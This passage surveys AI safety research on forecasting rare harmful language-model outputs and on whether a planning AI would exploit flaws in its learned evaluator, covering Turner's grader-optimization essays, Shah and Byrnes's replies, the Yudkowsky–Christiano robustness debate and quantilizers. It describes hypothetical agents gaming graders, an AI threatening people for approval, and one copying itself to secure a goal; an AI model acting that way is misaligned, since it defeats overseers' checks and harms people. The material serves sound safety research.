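$$-\log Q_p(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast continues the pattern:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
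|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Small errors in the sample can change the forecast a lot. If the figure for 1,000 queries were $10^{-4.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for a million queries would drop from 6.5% to 1.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They had a language model write as many as 100,000 queries for each topic. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries.

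Forecasts for the riskiest query were usually informative but sometimes badly wrong. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which matters because a low forecast gives developers false confidence.

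Most of these tests tracked the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to compute, but a model can convey the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts in that test were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but 100 to 500 samples per query are too few to detect very rare behaviour.

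They also forecast whether a model given instructions for an ordinary assistant, such as a sales or medical one, would choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Whether such choices predict a model's behaviour in real tasks is uncertain.

### Estimating the probability of one rare output

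A forecast of this kind starts from elicitation probabilities, and estimating very small ones by plain sampling takes a lot of computation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two less compute-intensive approaches to a related problem, estimating the probability that a random input makes a model output a particular *token* (a word or piece of a word).

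The researchers used three small language models and eight kinds of random input. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which the target output is more common, and corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$, then

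$$P(\text{target})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[x\text{ gives the target}]\right].$$

Suppose the target needs an input that normally turns up once in a million draws. If $q$ produces that input half the time, each occurrence has a weight of two millionths, so the average is still one in a million. The method depends on a search to find such inputs, and if the search finds none, the estimate is zero.

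*Activation extrapolation* estimates how often a failure occurs without needing an example of it. In the better of two versions, Wu and Hilton recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before its final step for 65,536 random inputs. They split each set of activations into a part that points in a direction relevant to the target output and a remainder, then combined every first part with every remainder to make 4.3 billion sets. Their estimate is the share of these sets that would produce the target. It can be wrong because the method treats the two parts as independent, and they may not be.

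Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, followed by activation extrapolation and then plain sampling. But activation extrapolation can do better than importance sampling when examples are hard to find. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it to the input. No feasible search would find an input that produces a given 256-bit code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate at about $2^{-256}$, because the codes behave like random numbers.

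A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, but with activation extrapolation, it could reduce a risk even when no search had found an example of the failure.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark. Importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for such zeros with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not normally know. The activation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

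Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones:

$$P(\text{target})=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{level }k\mid\text{level }k-1).$$

The method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats until some produce it. The probabilities of the steps multiply, so six steps at one in ten each give one in a million. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the older activation method on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method won because it tended to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer the older method. The new method's worst underestimates came from a poor model of how often extreme activations occur.

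These experiments covered only single tokens from small models. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. For a fixed request, they drew answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, and so far they have tested it only on single exchanges with fairly small models that don't reason at length before answering.

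They also measured how often a test with one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes accumulate too. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's 17.9% suggests the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but the higher figures may still include false alarms.

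*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts related methods from statistical physics and argues that behaviour too rare to appear during development is likely to become prominent in use. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measure the readability of texts from a small story-writing model, so they test the method more than safety.

### When the inputs change

All these estimates depend on where the inputs come from. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model. They suggest drawing test queries from past use and updating the forecast during deployment.

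If a failure has probability $p$ under the test distribution, and a new distribution makes no input more than $r$ times as common, the failure's new probability is at most $rp$. Best-of-N sampling makes no candidate more than $N$ times as common, so a failure with a probability of one in a billion has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being selected from 1,000 candidates, however highly it scores. A directed search has no such limit, because it can construct an input that random sampling would practically never produce and then use it every time.

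Ordinary rewording can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, none intended to defeat safety training. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest paraphrase. The lower estimate is too small to check by plain sampling, but the estimates for many other requests also shifted by orders of magnitude.

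Using 30% of the paraphrases, the researchers accurately predicted the chance that the riskiest of a given number of queries from the other 70% would exceed a chosen probability. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most queries in the 70% were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the 30%. The result is therefore weaker evidence about requests on new subjects.

Directed search can't replace these forecasts because, as Jones and colleagues note, it may find failures too rare to occur in practice or miss common ones by searching the wrong inputs.

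To cover both cases, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a test distribution that gives some probability to every input that could occur in use. If every such input had a probability of at least $\delta$, a failure probability below $\delta$ would mean that none of them caused the failure. But with 50,000 possible tokens and inputs of 100 tokens, even a uniform distribution would make $\delta$ only about $10^{-470}$, whereas the rarest outputs in Wu and Hilton's benchmark had probabilities around $10^{-9}$.

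## Whether an AI that plans would search against its own evaluator

The searches that broke image classifiers and KataGo came from outside the system under attack. A system that plans might run a similar search itself, as part of deciding what to do. The argument that this would make capable AI systems dangerous has three steps:

1. A capable agent compares many plans.
2. It ranks them with an evaluator that it has learned from examples.
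3. The top-ranked plan is therefore likely to be one that the evaluator overrates.

An agent might combine three trained networks: an action network that suggests promising actions, a world model that predicts their results, and a value network that scores those results. The agent explores many possible futures and takes the action that leads to the highest score. If the value network would mistakenly give some strange situation a very high score, this search tends to find it, even though nobody designed it to look for mistakes.

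### How many plans, and what ranks them

An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 30 steps has $10^{30}$ possible plans, so it can't examine them all. People usually consider only a handful. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who wrote several essays on this argument in 2022, gives the example of someone who compares three research directions and drops the best one because they felt grumpy while considering it. Errors of judgement do limited damage when someone compares so few options.

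Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replies that a short list of plans doesn't by itself make the choice safe, because something has to generate the list. If training rewarded the generator for plans that the evaluator rates highly, much of the search took place before the agent compared any plans.

The first step does fail for a system that only imitates, such as a language model trained purely to continue human text, because it has no component that looks for high-scoring plans. Fewer systems fit that description now, since developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks.

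The second step holds widely. Even KataGo, which was trained on the true results of games, picks its moves using a learned estimate of its chances. Designers can avoid a learned evaluator if they write down the exact actions they want. One of Turner's readers proposed a grader that no plan can fool, because it gives 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one particular way, and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed and narrowed his claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves, which are also the plans for which they would most want a capable planner.

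The third step depends on how large the evaluator's errors are and whether the agent can find them. Training on examples doesn't limit the largest error, but Shah points out that a flawed evaluator can still be safe to use if the agent can't find its flaws. The third step could therefore be true or false, depending on how capable the agent is relative to the evaluator.

A plan that the evaluator overrates may be useless but harmless. The argument that such plans are dangerous therefore needs the additional premise that they do harm when the agent carries them out.

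### Wanting high ratings and wanting the thing rated

Turner accepts the argument for agents whose main or only aim is to find plans that some grader scores highly, a design he calls *grader optimization*. He denies that the argument applies to capable agents in general.

To explain the difference, he imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. Suppose she could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. At first he studies. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve time near the gym. He studies a little less and visits the gym more. Once he is far cleverer than she is, he finds that writing certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at a particular angle would make his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He does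 so, because he cares about hard work only as a source of high ratings.

If she could make him care about working hard, he would still compare plans and might misjudge some. But the blackboard plan involves no work, so it wouldn't appeal to him, and he would have no reason to look for weaknesses in his own judgement.

The first boy consults only his model of his mother and never touches her actual ratings, so a secure grading system would not solve the problem. Turner thinks the same failure would occur with simpler goals, such as planting flowers or moving a strawberry, because the agent would still aim for the grader's score. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent.

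On his account, a value is something that influences decisions in certain circumstances. A person's liking for candy might consist of thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for candy when hungry, and someone who lost one of them would still like candy. None of these dispositions is a score to maximise, so they don't have to give the right answer for every imaginable plan.

A reflective agent can also choose what to think about. Suppose an AI that values diamonds could examine a plan containing an argument so persuasive that the AI would then give the plan the highest possible score. Before examining the plan, the AI can predict that the argument would deceive it and that it would end up with fewer diamonds. It therefore gives a low score to examining the plan and thinks about better ways to make diamonds instead. An agent that aimed only at high scores would examine the plan, because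 doing so would lead to the highest score.

Turner acknowledges limits to this claim. One correspondent suggested that the hard-working boy might read popular neuroscience, conclude that surgery would make him less distractible, ask a friend to operate, and die. Turner agreed that such an agent could make this mistake, but said that it would not be looking for plans that exploit its mistakes. An agent's values can also work against each other. For example, a taste for luxury might lead someone to justify buying an expensive laptop as a way to help the economy, which is a kind of motivated reasoning.

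### Who decides what counts as being fooled

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI systems with brain-like designs, replied that Turner's argument obscured the conflict. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to value diamonds. The AI ends up valuing diamonds as it understands them, and its understanding may differ from the programmer's. If it then finds a clever way to produce something that only it would call a diamond, the programmer would say it had exploited a loophole. But the AI would have no reason to avoid the idea, because by its own standards the idea is excellent and it has not been fooled.

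Byrnes also thought that Turner's objections applied only to simple graders that never change and judge plans only by their consequences. A grader could learn over time and mark a plan down for seeming sketchy. After they discussed it, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and added the definition of grader optimization given above. This clarified the term, but an agent's idea of a diamond can still differ from its programmer's.

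Shah questioned the definition. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, keeps one that increases the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats. To Shah, this looked like a search for plans that score highly on a diamond grader, which was supposedly the design to avoid.

Turner answered that the difference lies in the changes the program would think of. An agent rewarded in training for diamonds would make suggestions about mining and manufacturing, while the suggestions of one rewarded for a grader's output would include studying how the grader works. He admitted that he had no precise definition separating the two kinds of agent. Shah replied that the design's safety then depends on what happened in training, which Turner's comparison had left out.

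Turner's contrast shows that an agent, such as a person, can plan without aiming at high ratings. But his case has a serious gap because it gives developers no way to build such an agent or to check which kind they have.

### Values that training gets wrong

Shah's main objection is that Turner compares a flawed grader with a flawless set of values. The mother might instead produce a boy who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. If a developer mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards the AI for it, the reward strengthens a desire for pictures. A developer who rewards thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks may end up with an AI that fills the world with quartz. In these cases the agent competently pursues the wrong thing without deceiving itself.

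Turner replies that values don't need to be perfect. Of two people obsessed with diamonds, one might prefer pink stones and the other white, but either would make diamonds if given superhuman abilities, whereas an AI that aims at good ratings for its diamond plans would not. He therefore thinks the gap between a thing and its rating is much wider than the gap between two versions of wanting the thing. Shah thinks the answer depends on how large each gap is in practice, and that an AI that learned what he currently approves of might turn out well if its grader were hard enough to fool.

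He also doubts that reflection would protect an agent with roughly correct values. Suppose an AI with fleets of diamond factories finds a process that saves energy but adds impurities. A saving of 0.001% is worth a lot at that scale, so the AI spends time deciding how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency keeps leading it to borderline cases of its concept of a diamond, where an error is most likely. It doesn't want to make a mistake, but it has no independent standard to check its judgments against.

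Another critic expected reflection to make the problem worse. A person may notice that they have several habits of kindness, decide that these all serve some general principle, and then pursue the principle in ways that conflict with those habits. An AI could similarly turn a loose set of learned dispositions into an explicit goal and maximise it. Turner's point that dispositions have no score to maximise would then apply only early in the AI's development.

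Two people on LessWrong discussed whether training would leave an agent with a habit of exploiting errors. They imagined an agent that recognises diamonds correctly in ordinary cases but would also accept a fake. The one defending Turner's view saw no reason for the agent to think of the fake, since training had rewarded thoughts that led to diamonds and never rewarded looking for things the agent would mistake for diamonds.

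The critic answered that training might correct the wrong component. Suppose the planner finds a new flaw in the value network every 100 training steps, and human labels take 50 steps to fix it. The planner's habit of trying odd tricks is then rewarded half the time and never penalized, because the labels change only the value network. Once in use, the agent still has the habit and encounters situations with flaws that nobody has fixed. The defender thought that more consistently rewarded habits would replace it. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter, and the answer probably depends on how the training procedure divides credit between the networks.

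Byrnes later set out a more general version of the dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He considers an AI whose learning algorithm continually adjusts its desires to fit a reward function. The longer the algorithm runs, the better the desires match the reward function, including its errors. For example, if human approval earns reward, the AI may learn to get approval by threatening people.

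Developers could stop adjusting the desires at some point. People similarly avoid cigarettes so they never acquire the craving, much as Turner's reflective agent avoids plans that would deceive it. But an agent that protects its desires from change will protect bad ones as well as good ones. Desires fixed early also depend on accidents of training, and the agent has to extend them to situations that training never covered. Byrnes offers no solution and calls the choice "pick your poison".

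### Yudkowsky and Christiano on "weird squiggles"

If training could produce evaluators without exploitable errors, it would matter much less how an agent searches. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two influential writers on AI alignment, disagreed in 2018 about whether training could do this. Zack Davis's April 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes their exchange and weighs it against later experiments.

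Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learns, like those that adversarial examples reveal in image classifiers. Some inputs would look typical to the system but break the behaviour that people thought they had taught it. He predicted that by the time anyone was trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, every competitive method of supervised training would still leave squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no feasible amount of extra computing power would remove them. He also worried that if an optimization process were strong enough to reproduce human-like thought from labelled examples, people could no longer assume that the process itself was neutral, as they can with gradient descent.

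Christiano guessed that robustness is attainable, but that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than getting most images right. With enough of both, he thought adversarial training would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Davis leans towards Christiano's view, though he says he is not an expert and that it may be too early to judge. His main evidence is the finding by Gaziv and colleagues that changes designed to fool robust networks also change what people see. He thinks this suggests that adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry, and that better methods, perhaps using more computation, could remove them.

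The first commenter on the essay was less hopeful. Adversarial training requires a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for every attacked input. With photographs, researchers can limit how much each pixel changes and assume that the label stays the same. If the attacker is a superintelligence choosing among possible futures, no such limit applies, and a small change to a future can matter enormously. Developers would have to ask people to judge arbitrary situations, which would be slow, and people's judgement may have adversarial examples too. The commenter thought we would need to understand philosophical reasoning much better before we could extend human values to unfamiliar situations.

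Another commenter cited an image classifier with 22 billion parameters as evidence that scale helps. When an object's shape suggested one class and its texture another, the classifier chose the class that matched the shape 87% of the time. People do so 96% of the time, and earlier networks relied much more on texture. The first commenter questioned whether size alone had caused the improvement, since researchers were also trying to produce it. If such a correction takes a decade or more after the problem is discovered, it could come too late for the first very powerful systems.

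The commenters also disagreed about whether any network could robustly learn to tell good plans from bad ones. One argued that a tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the business succeeds, so the boundary between good and bad plans may be intricate at every scale. Most plans lie far from that boundary, but a search can find the ones near it. Another commenter replied that a definite function from plans to profits still exists, and that the problem is with current methods of approximating it. If the boundary is that intricate, Christiano's larger network might have to be impractically large.

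Yudkowsky's forecast has held up so far for image classifiers. Several companies are openly trying to build human-level AI, and the best robust classifier still fails on about a quarter of attacked photographs in a ten-class test. It is also less accurate on ordinary photographs than the best undefended networks, so it isn't fully competitive either. Salvatore and colleagues found in 2026 that most images they generated from even the best robust networks still looked like noise, though their method may have caused some of the noise.

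Christiano's prediction was conditional on having enough capacity and data, and nobody has met that condition. The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that current methods would need about a billion times more computation to reach their ceiling, which is close to human performance on the same attacked images. This gives Christiano some support, but needing that much computation would favour Yudkowsky in practice. The formula also concerns small changes to photographs, for which correct labels are easy to get. The first commenter objects that plans have no equivalent to these labels.

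*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations need only produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters, meaning those that give it an opportunity to go rogue. For an agent that plans, however, the inputs to its evaluator include every plan it considers, so the set of inputs that matter grows as it searches more widely. The essay also grants that an agent with long-term goals might find a harmful strategy that its other motivations don't rule out.

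### Helper models and continued relabelling

The search can also take place during training, before the system does any planning, as FAR.AI noted in its 2023 article on vulnerable machine learning systems. Many alignment proposals use a *helper* model, such as a reward model, to train or supervise a main system. Training pushes the main system towards whatever the helper scores highly, so training will tend to find the helper's weaknesses whether or not the main system aims for high ratings. Turner excludes this case from his argument because he is concerned with what an agent aims at after training. But if the helper rewards the wrong behaviour, the agent may acquire the wrong aims, which is Shah's objection again.

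Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, so developers might be able to improve the judge along with the planner. Turner doubts that judging is still easier when the planner exploits how the judge works to design misleading plans. Shah suggests giving the judge more information. A judge can infer almost nothing from a plan to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, but the reasoning behind the plan might reveal its purpose. This helps only if the judge can follow the stated reasoning and that reasoning actually produced the plan.

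A commenter on FAR.AI's argument replied that the helper only needs to be right about what the main system currently does, not about every input, and that regular fresh labels can keep it accurate. Each new batch of labels then makes a little more optimization safe.

To see why frequent labels help, suppose an exploit initially appears in one answer in a million, each round of training makes it ten times as common, and reviewers check 1,000 random answers after every round.

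| Round | Share of answers with the exploit | Expected number in that round's sample | Chance that reviewers have seen it by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 1% | 10 | over 99.99% |

Reviewers will almost certainly see the exploit by the time it appears in 1% of answers, and they can label it as bad. If the developers had trained for six rounds before collecting any labels, the exploit could have appeared in nearly every answer.

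This remedy works well for a chatbot that writes too much or flatters its users. But reviewers have to recognise the exploit, and it has to be harmless enough to happen a few times before anyone corrects it. The protection also ends if developers freeze the evaluator while the agent keeps learning or searching.

### Limiting the search with quantilizers

Developers could also make the agent search less hard, for example by giving it a goal that it can fully achieve, so that it has no reason to go further. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* explains why this can fail. Suppose an agent gets a score of 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Filling the cauldron gives a 99.9% chance of success. Making copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron, in case something removes the water, gives a 99.99% chance. An agent that maximises its expected score will prefer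 to make the copies, even though the goal is modest.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which she analysed in a 2016 paper, limits the selection instead of the goal. It picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted *base distribution* $\gamma$, such as the plans that competent people would produce for the same task, so no plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If $c(p)\ge 0$ is the harm that plan $p$ would do, and $Q(p)$ is the probability that the quantilizer picks it,

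$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_p Q(p)\,c(p)\;\le\;\sum_p\frac{\gamma(p)}{q}\,c(p)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. This limit holds even if every harmful plan gets the top score, and it doesn't require knowing which plans are harmful or how the evaluator misjudges them.

For example, suppose one in a million plans in the base distribution is harmful and the scores of the others follow a standard normal distribution. The table gives the average score of the selected plan when it is harmless, and the risk of selecting a harmful plan in the worst case, where all the harmful plans rank at the top.

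| Fraction $q$ | Average score of a sound pick | Highest chance of a harmful pick | Highest chance of at least one in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.000001 | No sound picks remain | Certain | Certain |

Best-of-1,000 sampling and a quantilizer with $q=0.001$ have the same limit on how much more likely they can make any plan, but best-of-1,000 sampling has a slightly lower average score, 3.24. For any given limit, no selection method gets a higher average score than the quantilizer.

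Limiting harm this way also limits ability. Choosing from the top 0.1% instead of the top 1% raises the average score by only 0.7 but multiplies the possible harm by ten. The limit also applies to brilliant plans. If people would think of a certain cure once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with $q=0.001$ will choose it at most once in a billion. The method is therefore better suited to ordinary tasks than to problems nobody has solved yet.

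The guarantee also weakens if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. With 20 decisions in a row and $q=0.1$ for each, a particular sequence can become $10^{20}$ times as likely as in the base distribution. To keep the limit at $1/q$, the agent has to quantilize over whole plans, which requires a base distribution over them.

Turner asks where that distribution would come from. Random sequences of actions are unsuitable because nearly all of them accomplish nothing, and the few that score well might do so by building a dangerous AI. Human behaviour is a safer choice, but developers would have to use a model trained to imitate it, and the bound would then be relative to the model. If people choose a harmful plan once in a billion attempts but the model does so once in a million, a quantilizer with $q=0.001$ can choose one as often as once in a thousand attempts, rather than the once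 in a million that the bound would allow if it were relative to human behaviour.
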